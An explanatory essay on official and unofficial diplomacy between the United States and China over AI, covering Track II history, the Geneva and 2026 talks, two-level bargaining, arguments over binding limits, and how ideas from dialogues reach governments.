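# Official and unofficial diplomacy over AI: Track I, Track II, confidential channels and non-state actors

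## Track I, Track II and the channels between them

Track I diplomacy is talk between officials who speak for their governments. Track II diplomacy is talk between people without a government mandate, such as scholars, scientists and former officials, usually from countries that distrust each other. In Track 1.5, serving officials also attend, either in a personal capacity or as observers. These terms developed in diplomacy over wars and nuclear weapons. American and Chinese experts have held such unofficial meetings on AI since about 2018.

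The United States and China now talk about AI both officially and unofficially. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a government dialogue on the technology and a line for reporting serious incidents, as the journalist Ben Berkowitz reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Meanwhile, the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run an unofficial dialogue on AI and national security for seven years. Two of its American participants, Ryan Hass and David Edelman, discuss it in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026). The official and unofficial meetings can look alike, because their subjects overlap and Hass and Edelman both used to work in government. To tell such meetings apart, it helps to ask whether anyone in the room can commit a government to something, and who learns afterwards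 what people said there.

### Where the terms come from

Track II diplomacy was practiced before it had that name. In the early 1960s John Burton, a scholar and former high-ranking Australian diplomat, wanted people from both sides of a conflict to explore its causes together. He thought it useless to invite officials, because they come to advance and defend positions, according to *Track Two Diplomacy at Sixty* (CIPS, 2021).

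The name came some twenty years later from Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer. *Foreign policy according to Freud* (Davidson and Montville, 1981) looked at what Americans and Russians could constructively discuss. Montville reasoned that if official diplomacy was Track One, unofficial attempts to resolve differences could be Track Two; the numbers had no deeper meaning. *Track Two Diplomacy* (Montville, 2006) quoted the original definition of Track Two as "unofficial, non-structured interaction", always open-minded, often altruistic and "strategically optimistic". The definition rested on the assumption that people on both sides can respond to good will and reasonableness.

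Peter Jones, in *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, credits Montville with a drier wording from the same year, which other writers have repeated. It defines Track Two as informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations who want to develop strategies, influence public opinion and organise resources in ways that might help resolve their conflict. This wording describes an aim, while the one Montville quotes describes an attitude, and neither is precise enough to settle who counts as a participant. Jones doubts that any definition could cover every case, since participants range from people with no official ties to officials "acting in their private capacity". He also thinks it unfortunate that the word "diplomacy" stuck, because the people who do this work are not diplomats, a title that belongs to those who officially represent their countries.

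### Who can promise, and who hears about it

A Track I delegate has a government mandate, and the government can commit itself to what the delegate agrees to. The mandate matters more than whether the delegate holds a government job. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP) notes in *Conducting Track II Peacemaking* that a private citizen whom a government appoints to mediate on its behalf is doing official work, and gives former president Jimmy Carter as an example.

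Track II participants can explore ideas, but they cannot promise anything on a government's behalf. An American who tried might violate the Logan Act of 1799, under which citizens face up to three years in prison if they deal with a foreign government without authority to influence its conduct in a dispute with the United States. Edelman told Brookings that governments keep "total deniability" over the results of Track II talks and may adopt some of the ideas or none. Montville wrote in 1987 that Track Two was in no way a substitute for official relations. His example of success, the Oslo talks between Israelis and Palestinians, began as the unofficial initiative of a Norwegian scholar but had become official diplomacy by the time Yitzhak Rabin and Yasser Arafat shook hands on the White House lawn in 1993.

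Official delegations routinely report to their capitals, and governments then decide what to publish. In September 2026 the public learned of the AI dialogue from a fact sheet that the White House released late on a Friday night. Track II participants have no such duty to report, but many do, and organisers want them to. USIP's *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy* lists the usual routes, which range from confidential briefings and memos to speeches and newspaper opinion pieces. In Track 1.5, officials hear everything at first hand. The format appeals to them because they can go beyond government talking points without fear that their remarks will become public.

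### Three people who are hard to place

Some former officials brief their old colleagues in government about unofficial talks. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, joined a closed meeting of American and Chinese experts in Thailand in May 2024. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) reported on the meeting. The American team had gone over its plans with Pentagon officials beforehand and expected to see them again afterwards. Another participant, a former senior official who spoke anonymously, said that people like them go to their old colleagues and "basically debrief over a beer".

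Shanahan belongs in Track II because he can sign nothing and the Pentagon can disown whatever he proposes. But he is much closer to an envoy as a source of information. The Pentagon learns nearly as much from him as if it had sent someone, though it relies on the memory of a person who believes in the dialogue. Reports also reach Beijing. The anonymous participant assumed that every meeting included somebody whose job was to collect information on the Americans, and did not mind, because an intelligence report would carry the American message to the Chinese government faster.

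A Chinese scholar at a state-linked institute is harder to classify. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, has helped to fund several US-China dialogues, including the one at Brookings, and so has some stake in their reputation. Its *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* nonetheless reports that Chinese participants come only with the Communist Party's permission. In formal sessions they often read out prepared statements that follow the Party line, though they may talk more candidly on the side. Such a scholar has no authority to commit the Chinese government. If she hints at a concession, her listeners learn something useful about what she can safely say, but they have not received a promise.

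A scholar with no official mandate may also carry messages for her government, and the other participants may not know when she is doing so. A former American policymaker told Founders Pledge that in 2020, when parts of the Chinese military feared an American attack in the South China Sea, Chinese officials first signalled their alarm through unofficial dialogues with American institutions. The warning reached the Pentagon, whose leaders then called their Chinese counterparts to reassure them. This account rests on one unnamed source.

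Writers disagree about how to classify meetings that serving officials attend "in a personal capacity". USIP places them in Track 1.5. NTI, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes a US-China nuclear dialogue of this kind, which brought think-tank experts and retired officials together with active government and military officials. In *Outsourcing Diplomacy*, Tracci (2019) counts government representatives acting in a non-official capacity under Track II. The label affects how one judges results. If a dialogue that included several serving officers later shapes a treaty, that is weak evidence that scholars and retired generals could have done it alone. Reserving Track II for meetings without serving officials keeps those cases separate.

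Even so, speaking in a "personal capacity" only partly separates an official from her government. Suppose a deputy director in a foreign ministry says over dinner that her government might accept outside inspection of some of its data centres. Formally, she has given her own opinion, and her ministry can say so the next morning. Her listeners will still, with good reason, report the remark as information about the ministry's thinking.

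Founders Pledge largely avoids the term "Track 1.5" because so many dialogues labelled Track II amount to the same thing. Both sides usually understand that the other will brief its government, whether or not an official is in the room. Sometimes officials even suggest an idea for unofficial participants to float, so that they can watch the reaction before raising it themselves. The distinction is blurred because participants without an official mandate can still report to their governments to varying degrees, and organisers have good reason to want more reporting. In USIP's experience, unofficial dialogues succeed most when they have some connection to formal policymaking, and Founders Pledge advises donors against funding any that have none. A meeting that no government heard about would be purely Track II but would do little to change policy. But Burton worried that the closer participants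 are to their governments, the more likely they are to defend positions instead of thinking aloud.

Back channels and incident channels belong to neither unofficial track. A back channel is a secret line between decision-makers that bypasses their own official negotiators. The USIP primer notes that people often use the term for Track 1.5 and Track II, but a workshop of scholars is not a back channel in this sense. An incident channel is a standing line for alerts rather than bargaining, over which one government can warn another of a serious AI failure or misuse. Washington and Beijing agreed on one in 2026.

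### Why AI fits the scheme badly

The harms that governments and experts meet to discuss fall roughly into accidents, loss of control and misuse. In an accident, a software fault might cause an autonomous weapon to kill another country's pilot. Loss of control means that an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer correct or stop. American experts raised this danger at conferences and private meetings in Shanghai and Beijing, as IST describes in *Ahead of Beijing*. Misuse covers terrorists or criminals who use AI for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and Edelman and Hass report that both Washington and Beijing worry about it.

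Track I diplomacy is built on the assumption that the people who can commit a government also control what they are negotiating over. This is more or less true of missiles, because a government that promises to scrap a hundred of them can order its own forces to do it. With AI, the government must first bind a company through a law, a licence or a contract, and it may not know enough about the company's models to write one well. Contrasting AI with nuclear weapons, Edelman said that AI is a private-sector invention, with much help from academia, and that no state has a monopoly on it. He added that in United Nations language "intergovernmental" generally means that companies and civil society are not invited.

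An AI executive therefore doesn't fit neatly into either track. She cannot bind her country, but her company could adopt a safeguard next week that a ministry would need a year to legislate. Inviting her also has a drawback. *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a student research project by Ebner, Jamal and colleagues at Geneva's Graduate Institute, drew on a survey and interviews with experts on AI governance. It found that companies hold essential expertise and control how models develop, but respondents ranked them lowest of all the actors on the qualities that governance needs, largely because of the profit motive and a lack of transparency and accountability.

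Promises about AI are also hard to check because AI is software. Satellites can photograph data centres as well as missile silos, and Founders Pledge acknowledges that AI hardware may leave a detectable footprint. But a photograph of a data centre does not show what a model inside it can do, and a rival who cannot find out may assume the worst. This makes information from people, and therefore unofficial meetings, more valuable, but it also gives participants more to gain by lying. A participant who exaggerates her country's abilities could speed up the race that the meeting was meant to slow.

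In an exercise for the unofficial dialogue that Shanahan joined, participants worked through a scenario in which a faulty algorithm caused an unintended strike that killed a pilot. The countries had invented names such as Green-Land and Blue-Land. The former senior official told DefenseScoop the group quickly saw that in a tense moment neither side would believe the strike was unintended. To have any hope of proving it, a country would need to have already done a great deal of work on safety standards and openness. The American side went on to press for common standards for testing AI-enabled weapons and for investigating accidents.

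The last difficulty is that the same research can make a system both safer and more powerful. Founders Pledge gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people judge a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones they prefer. It can curb harmful behaviour, but it also makes the model more useful, including to a military. Biological research had this problem earlier. After the United States renounced biological weapons under President Nixon, it kept up defensive research at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ken Alibek, who worked in the Soviet programme and later defected, wrote that the Soviets took that research as a sign of a hidden offensive programme. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

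Some safety methods can also make AI models more capable, so a government offering to share them has to consider what else it is giving away, while the recipient has to consider why it is being offered them. The official US-China dialogue faces this problem directly, because Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, expected it to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For unofficial meetings, Founders Pledge suggests that organisers rule out some topics in advance if discussing them might hand over powerful capabilities. Organisers then have to guess which safety advice would also strengthen the other side's models.

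## Official talks on AI: who can commit a government

Authority to commit is the power to make a promise that binds a government or an organisation. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers can conclude a treaty because of their office, while almost anyone else needs a document from their government known as "full powers". In the United States, a treaty signed by the president also needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators voting, so presidents often settle for executive agreements or joint statements, which a successor can drop.

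A delegate who can bind her government has to watch her words, because the other side may treat a stray remark as an offer. She works from instructions negotiated among several ministries and has to consult her government before departing from them. If she wonders aloud whether her country could accept foreign inspectors, she may give away a bargaining position and start a row in her own legislature, whereas a scholar who did the same would risk only a little embarrassment.

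### Bargaining abroad and at home

The political scientist Robert Putnam described diplomacy as a two-level game in his 1988 article *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. Negotiators bargain with each other, and each also bargains with the people at home whose consent she needs. Putnam called all the agreements she could get through at home her "win-set". Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap. Consent here means more than a vote in parliament, since a deal can also fail if a ministry delays carrying it out or an army ignores an order.

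Suppose American and Chinese negotiators are considering three agreements on AI, and each government needs certain people's consent. The invented scores below show how much those people would gain or lose compared with having no agreement. They block any agreement that has a negative score for them.

| Possible agreement | United States | China | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each country warns the other of serious AI incidents | +1 | +1 | Survives |
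| Both countries test powerful models before release, to a standard written in Washington | +2 | −1 | China blocks it |
| The United States eases its controls on chip exports, and Chinese companies stop offering their strongest models for free download | −1 | +2 | The United States blocks it |

Only the warnings survive. But if the negotiators combine the testing standard with the chip deal, each country's total comes to +1, and they might hope to win approval for both together. These totals, however, add up gains and losses that fall on different people. Members of Congress who want to keep chips from China get nothing they value from a testing standard, and if they can block the package on their own, a positive national total won't get it approved.

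Rewriting the testing standard might work better. Cai Cuihong, a scholar at Fudan University in Shanghai, wrote in May 2026 that China would not accept risk frameworks defined by the United States alone, but she favoured exchanging methods for evaluating models. A newsletter on AI safety in China summarised her views in *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. If engineers from both countries wrote the standard, the American score might fall to +1 and the Chinese score rise to +1, and the agreement would survive.

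Putnam also concluded that a negotiator may break a promise because she never meant to keep it or because her own side won't let her, and that the other country often can't tell which. He found that a small win-set can be an advantage too, since an envoy who says Congress will never accept a proposal may get better terms if her counterpart believes her. Chinese negotiators can make similar claims about their military or security ministries, and outsiders are less able to check them.

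Donald Trump has himself kept the American win-set small. After the September 2026 summit, he said he would leave the regulation of advanced AI "exactly where it is" (Mills 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). Putnam also allowed for a leader who refuses a deal that the people at home would have accepted.

### Geneva and Peru

American and Chinese officials held their first talks devoted to AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in California to hold them. They issued separate accounts instead of a joint statement and announced no date for a second round. The Americans wanted to discuss the risks of advanced AI and what they saw as Chinese misuse of it, while the Chinese protested against American restrictions on their AI industry and argued that the United Nations should lead on global rules.

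Diplomats and policy officials led both delegations. R Street, a free-market think tank in Washington, puts much of the blame on Beijing for sending foreign ministry representatives without technical training. Its paper *AI Dialogue with China*, published shortly before the Beijing summit of May 2026, argues that this choice "greatly limited the substance of the dialogue". Engineers could have compared ways of testing a model, but they could not have settled the dispute over export controls, which would probably have dominated the meeting whoever attended.

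Chinese officials also had reason to suspect that limits on advanced AI were meant to keep China in second place, since the United States wanted to discuss those limits while denying China the chips to build it. This suspicion has persisted since the Geneva talks. Cai warned in 2026 that AI security should not become an all-purpose excuse for restricting civilian AI, open-source models and scientific exchange. That September, Xi told Trump at the White House that the two countries should each develop their strengths instead of guarding against each other, according to the Xinhua report by 李 and 颜 (2026), *习近平同美国总统特朗普会谈*.

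In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* credits the Geneva talks for this agreement. The talks did come first, but the evidence that they led to the agreement is weak. Less than two weeks before them, a State Department official had publicly asked China and Russia for such a commitment, so Washington was already pursuing it by other means.

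The Peru statement was also about as easy to accept at home as any agreement on military AI could be. No lobby in either country wanted machines to launch nuclear missiles, and the promise required no new law or inspectors. The statement doesn't specify how much AI may do before a human decides, for example in sorting radar data or recommending a response. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University considers a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. He proposes that the two governments agree on more detailed red lines and bring in Britain, France and Russia.

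### The trade negotiators take over

Officials did not formally discuss AI risks again for about two years. During Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, the two presidents agreed to set up a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Bessent counted the planned talks among the visit's three most important results and wanted them to stop powerful models from spreading to "non-state actors", apparently meaning terrorists and criminals. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more broadly of a race to the top on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off. So the governments had agreed to talk without settling the agenda, much as they had before Geneva.

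Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they took about four months to start. *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reports that they began in New York in September, as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. The Chinese commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue, but it was the first only within the trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the two sides, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The agenda also included tariff cuts, a new trade council and an investment council.

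AI got little time. In *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to Chinese state television, cited a person close to the Chinese negotiators as saying that the schedule had been very tight and that the two governments planned to take up specific issues in November. The Geneva talks had not defined what counts as a major risk or which kinds of model behaviour amount to a serious loss of control, and the commentary suggested that the next round should begin with such definitions.

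R Street objects to putting the Treasury in charge because it has no expertise in AI safety and finance officials may be tempted to bring home a signed text that looks good at a summit. The objection has some merit, but unlike the diplomats in Geneva, Bessent and He had easy access to their leaders and could trade tariffs and purchases for a concession on AI. They were better placed to make a promise than to judge whether it made technical sense, and engineers on their delegations could have helped with that.

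Days later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the two governments made the dialogue permanent and agreed to open an incident channel. In the texts printed in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese State Council promised it "in November 2026". These commitments were procedural and set no limits on AI. Mills reported that Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, acknowledged that the summit had brought "no specific new AI developments".

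### What happened in November

It is unclear whether the November round took place. In September, Bessent said senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen to discuss AI risks, according to Sing Tao Daily's *中美將於深圳重啟AI安全對話 商討風險管控與應急機制* (2026). On 10 November he said in New York that the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, The Straits Times reported. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November, on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific economies. Neither the official Chinese account of their meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks the next day mention a separate session on AI. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), a commentary by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round as due that month.

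Officials may have met quietly, treated the summit as the round of talks, or postponed it. He Lifeng attended the leaders' meeting and Bessent had travelled to Shenzhen with Trump, so the two men, who had led the September talks, could easily have discussed AI there. But by early December neither government had published anything on the definitions that Yuyuan Tantian had hoped the round would settle.

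The leaders discussed AI, but accounts of what they agreed differ. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to prevent AI safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's report by 杨 and 王 (2026), *习近平会见美国总统特朗普*. Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports the interview and Trump's remark the same day that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress the technology.

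Bessent described a firmer promise in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He called it one of the major achievements of the trip, but gave two versions of it. The first requires humans to take part in any military decision that AI makes. The second says that neither side may launch a major military operation unless a human is involved. An air-defence gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile would break the first version but comply with the second.

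The Chinese account contains neither version. Xi's general call for human control is compatible with both, but it doesn't mention the armed forces. The Peru statement is better established, since Chinese scholars such as Sun treat it as an existing consensus to build on. Bessent can speak for Trump but cannot commit Xi, so American officials would be unwise to rely on the military pledge until Beijing confirms it in its own words. They may be able to ask for that confirmation in mid-December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami.

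### Cutting off talks as a punishment

Governments often suspend official talks to punish each other over other disputes. Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022. Within days China cancelled three sets of military talks and suspended cooperation on climate change, drug trafficking, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants. Climate talks resumed after Presidents Biden and Xi met that November, but the military talks resumed only after their next summit, a year later.

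China suspended talks on drugs and the climate over Pelosi's visit, although the visit had nothing to do with either subject and China had its own interests in both. It did so because suspending a meeting lets a government show anger while giving up little, and the decision can be reversed quickly. Washington does similar things. In February 2023 Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a trip to Beijing after a Chinese balloon drifted across the United States. In July 2024, two months after the Geneva meeting on AI, China halted talks on nuclear arms control in response to American arms sales to Taiwan. The practice is most harmful when the talks are meant to prevent accidents, because they stop just as relations become tense and an accident becomes harder to explain.

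Any quarrel over tariffs or chips could halt an AI dialogue that is part of the trade consultations, but both governments want those consultations for their own sake. In a video call on 6 November 2026, the Chinese side complained about new American economic restrictions, but both sides agreed to keep using the consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026). Ten days later, and three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington again tightened its controls on advanced AI chips, but Xi still met Trump.

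That is encouraging, but it covers only a few weeks when both leaders badly wanted calm. A dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Trump to do the right thing on Taiwan and so avoid major swings in relations, shortly before turning to cooperation on AI.

### Talk, but sign nothing

Some Americans doubt that official talks should lead to any agreement. R Street supports talks with China but doesn't want Washington to sign any agreement that limits AI.

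1. A formal limit holds back only the country that honours it.
2. Outsiders cannot tell whether a country is honouring a limit on AI. Inspectors can measure a battleship's tonnage, but the number of parameters in a model (the values that training adjusts) is a poor guide to what it can do, and research that obeys a treaty looks just like research that breaks it.
3. A country can cheat or withdraw at little cost.
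4. The country that keeps its word will therefore fall behind one that does not.
5. Talks, voluntary norms and crisis lines bring benefits without holding anyone back, so Washington should stop there.

The argument also depends on the assumption that China is more likely to cheat than the United States. Without that assumption, Washington would have as much to gain from a broken treaty as to lose. Chinese officials can make the same argument with the countries reversed, and their fear of a trap is close to that argument.

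R Street supports its case with two treaties. In 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited their battleships. Japan withdrew in 1934 and began to build without limits, and by then the others had spent years planning their navies around the agreed numbers. The case shows that a treaty can end at a bad moment, but it is weak evidence about limits that nobody can check, because Japan left openly and battleships are hard to hide. To show that the treaty hurt those who kept it, R Street would also have to compare the result with the naval race that would have happened without it.

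The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 is a closer match. It had no inspection system, and the Soviet Union built up its secret programme after signing it. This strongly supports the premise that a country can hide a violation when the work looks like ordinary science. It is weaker evidence that the treaty put the United States at a disadvantage, because Washington had already renounced such weapons in 1969 and would have had none even without signing.

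The strength of the argument depends on what an agreement limits. It is convincing for a cap on model capabilities, because a government could secretly train a stronger model and gain a real advantage. A limit on the number of large data centres would be easier to check, since satellites can photograph them.

Chinese scholars who want agreements mostly ask for narrower cooperation. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that Xiao Qian, deputy director of an international security centre at Tsinghua, calls a sweeping framework between the two countries "unrealistic". She proposes technical exchanges on how to evaluate safety, joint or parallel exercises, work on shared terms and ways to communicate about incidents. Cai would likewise limit cooperation to high-risk matters such as cyberattacks and loss of control. These proposals largely avoid R Street's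 objection, because a country would gain little by cheating on them. If China sent no engineers to a joint exercise, the Americans would notice at once and would have given up nothing.

An exchange of testing methods is less safe, because safety research often also makes models more capable. Outsiders cannot verify a promise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons, and a country that secretly broke it might be able to react faster in a war. Such a promise rests mainly on each government's own fear that a machine could start a war by mistake. That fear may be a good reason to trust the promise, but a treaty would not strengthen that reason.

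R Street wants crisis channels and a growing consensus on military AI, a position close to Xiao's. It praises the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow as an example of talk without arms control, but the two governments set up the line by signing a memorandum in 1963. The advice to sign nothing must therefore mean not signing limits on what American developers may build.

The remaining disagreement is about where small agreements lead. R Street fears that they will drift into binding limits, while Sun openly hopes to deepen them. Each further step would need domestic approval in both countries, which has been difficult to get in Washington. Abiri argues in Caixin that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, because an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He adds that an idea hindering this in the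 United States has already become policy.

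## How ideas from unofficial dialogue reach governments

People in unofficial talks cannot sign agreements for their governments, so their work changes policy only if officials take something from it. Scholars call this movement of ideas, information or people into government decisions "transfer". *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking* (Paffenholz and Hashem, 2022) quotes an early definition by the psychologist Ronald Fisher. It covers both effects, such as a changed attitude, and outcomes, such as a framework for negotiations, that move from unofficial meetings to policymakers. Later writers widened the term to include ideas that spread "downwards" to the public or "laterally" to other unofficial dialogues. Those ideas may eventually reach a government, but agreements between states depend mostly on what reaches officials directly.

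### Five routes

Information about the other side is the easiest thing to pass on. When rivals assume the worst about each other's hidden programmes, each arms in response and frightens the other into arming further, which political scientists call the security dilemma. Dialogue gives the analysts who write threat assessments information to use instead of worst-case assumptions. Founders Pledge cites the political scientist Matthew Evangelista, who found that Soviet moderates relied on foreign contacts even for basic figures on Soviet and American forces, because their own military kept them secret. In a more recent dialogue on nuclear weapons, Chinese delegates told Americans that China would not make nuclear threats over Taiwan.

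Participants also learn by watching other delegations. They can see who was sent, who defers to whom, and whether an eminent scientist who worries about safety is listened to by her colleagues. An observant participant can learn much of this even when a delegation lies.

Officials can also adopt work that unofficial experts have already done. Founders Pledge calls this a "diplomatic subsidy", adapting the term from a theory of lobbying. The theory holds that lobbyists often do research and drafting for legislators who already agree with them but are short of staff, rather than trying to convert opponents. Unofficial experts can likewise compare legal interpretations, agree on definitions or draft part of a treaty. Scientists helped to ease the deadlock in talks on a nuclear test ban by proposing sealed seismic detectors. A delegation that keeps bringing long research reports may also shame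 the other side into starting its own research.

Some participants later enter government. Herbert Kelman, a Harvard psychologist, and his colleagues ran workshops for influential Israelis and Palestinians for more than twenty years. *A Social-Psychological Approach To Conflict Resolution* (Demirdöğen, 2011) describes one that Kelman and Nadim Rouhana began in 1990 with six people from each side. It met five times up to August 1993. When official negotiations opened in 1991, four of the six original Palestinians became key members of their negotiating team. The following year, several of the Israelis became ambassadors or took cabinet posts. These participants knew the other side's limits better than most newcomers would have. But Kelman had picked them because they were influential, so a government that needed negotiators would probably have considered the same people anyway.

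Ideas also reach governments through trial balloons, which are proposals that officials ask unofficial participants to raise for them. These spare diplomats embarrassment if the other side objects, but the reaction is easy to misread, since a delegate may dismiss a proposal only because she has no instructions about it.

Finally, unofficial contacts can continue after a change of government. Founders Pledge imagines an American president who makes progress with a rival on a dangerous technology, then loses an election to someone with no interest in talks. The unofficial dialogue continues, perhaps joined by officials who have just lost their jobs, so the next administration doesn't have to start over four years later. Since some dialogues lean slightly liberal, Founders Pledge recommends inviting more conservatives, who could keep a dialogue respectable under a Republican president. Republican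 presidents have also found it easier to get treaties through the Senate.

Henry Kissinger's career shows how hard it is to credit a dialogue with a later policy. In 1967 he was invited to Prague through Pugwash, an international network of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons. A Czech contact there told him that the Soviets feared a rapprochement between Washington and Beijing. By 1969 he was national security adviser, and he later helped bring that rapprochement about. Founders Pledge, which recounts the episode, doubts that the meeting was decisive, because Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border by 1969 and any adviser might have seen the opportunity.

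Unofficial work can also decline when official talks collapse. Çuhadar and Dayton (2012), in *Oslo and Its Aftermath*, listed 79 unofficial initiatives between Israelis and Palestinians from 1992 to 2004. Between the Oslo agreement of 1993 and the uprising that began in 2000, 28 of them aimed mainly to produce ideas for a settlement. Only nine did after official negotiations collapsed. The later period was shorter, which explains part of the fall, but the number of initiatives aimed at improving relationships stayed at 14. Dialogues meant to supply ideas to official negotiations therefore seem to depend on those negotiations taking place, or at least on the hope that they will.

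### Kelman's three routes

Kelman thought his workshops had helped prepare the Oslo agreement by training people who could later negotiate, producing ideas that negotiators could use, and creating a political atmosphere in which the two sides were open to a new relationship.

A change in atmosphere is harder to trace than an appointment or a draft. *Interactive Conflict Resolution* (Rouhana, 2000) describes how such a change might come about. Israeli law used to forbid Israelis to meet representatives of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). When members of parliament and a former ambassador met a PLO representative in a workshop, they made such contact look more normal. Hundreds of other meetings, many organised by Europeans, gradually built a group of influential people on both sides who favoured negotiation. Once the Israeli government had its own reasons to talk to the PLO, it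 could draw on their support.

Rouhana, who organised some of these meetings with Kelman, found no evidence that they pushed Israel into negotiating. He gives more weight to the continuing confrontation with the Palestinians, the weakness of the PLO after the Gulf War and the collapse of the Soviet Union. He also thinks ideas from a workshop may go unused until the balance of power or the leadership changes. He borrows the political scientist Alexander George's description of workshops as a capital investment in political ideas, and warns that the investment may bring no return.

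### The argument for Track II

The case for unofficial dialogue can be set out as an argument:

1. Governments lack the time and expertise to work through some dangerous problems on their own.
2. People without a mandate can explore those problems without committing anyone.
3. Their ideas reach the officials who decide.
4. What reaches those officials is accurate.
5. Governments therefore decide better with unofficial dialogue than without it.

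Edelman, who has worked in government, told Brookings that officials do not have time to sit through 100-hour dialogues or write 50-page studies of every question, and rely on outsiders to do so. Governments also struggle to keep technical staff, and few people anywhere understand both AI policy and US-China relations.

But something other than a shortage of time may be preventing an agreement. According to the lobbying theory that Founders Pledge borrows, a subsidy such as free research helps people who already want the result, but won't move a leader who doesn't. The people who provide the help also bring their own opinions. Nearly half of the organisers whom Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed worried about inviting the "usual suspects", people already well disposed to peacemaking. An official who hears mainly from such people may overestimate what the other country would accept.

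To let participants explore ideas without commitment, Kelman chose people who had influence but held no policymaking position. An official's remarks "might be construed as policy", he explains in the Weatherhead Center's *In Conversation with Herbert C. Kelman*. Unofficial participants avoid this problem only if their own governments let them speak freely, and many governments do not. A delegate who only repeats the official line isn't exploring ideas, and if she seems more candid at dinner, her counterpart cannot easily tell whether she is pretending.

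Some good cases support the claim that ideas from unofficial dialogue reach decision-makers. Lieberfeld (2002), in *Evaluating the Contributions of Track-Two Diplomacy to Conflict Termination in South Africa*, studied three unofficial initiatives and concluded that meetings between white South Africans and the African National Congress from 1985 to 1990 contributed directly to official decisions about negotiating, and indirectly to public opinion and party politics. Founders Pledge adds that an authoritarian system can be surprisingly easy to influence, because an idea that wins over the top leader can prevail against strong opposition lower down. It considers this chance to put a neglected danger on several governments' agendas at once the strongest reason to fund dialogues. However, a leader who dislikes an idea can also block it.

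Many other ideas from unofficial dialogue have had no effect on governments. Paffenholz and Hashem interviewed 31 people involved in peace efforts in Yemen and Syria and held workshops with 25. Unofficial groups in both countries mostly failed to influence the official negotiations, chiefly because those negotiations had stalled, but also because funding was sporadic and the organisers coordinated poorly. Interviewees gave some examples of success, but with little detail and often some cynicism. None of the successes described in detail came from an initiative that women led or took part in, which suggests that a dialogue may include people whom official talks exclude and still not get their views heard.

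Organisers are also unreliable witnesses to their own influence. They need funding, and Founders Pledge admits that their self-promotion makes many claims of success hard to assess. Rouhana points out that motives and ordinary errors of thinking can both lead practitioners to overestimate what they have achieved. Influence can also be underestimated, because an official who adopts a professor's idea has little reason to say where she got it. Most of the organisers Çuhadar and Dayton interviewed had only vague notions of how their participants would change policy. One believed in inviting only members of the elite, another technical experts with political connections, and a third journalists, but nobody had tested these beliefs.

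### How much a reassurance is worth

A delegate's claims may be inaccurate. She may lie, repeat what her government has told her to say, or sincerely pass on something false. How much a listener should believe her depends on how likely she would be to say the same thing if it were untrue.

Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a rival country has no secret weapons programme. At an unofficial meeting, a delegate from that country tells her there is none. The analyst judges that the delegate would say this 90% of the time if there were no programme and 60% of the time if there were one. In 100 such situations, the country would have no programme in 50, and the delegate would truthfully deny having one in 45 of them. In the 50 where a programme existed, the delegate would falsely deny it in 30. Of these 75 denials, 45 would be true, so the analyst should raise her estimate that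 there is no programme from 50% to 60%.

If the delegate has instructions to reassure everyone whatever the facts, the analyst would hear all 100 reassurances, and half of them would be true. Her belief should therefore stay at 50%, no matter how warm or senior the delegate is.

Silence can be more revealing than a reassurance. If the first delegate, who has no such instructions, avoids giving the reassurance, the analyst is in one of the remaining 25 situations, and only five of those have no programme. Her confidence that there is no programme should fall by 30 percentage points, to 20%, whereas a reassurance raised it by ten.

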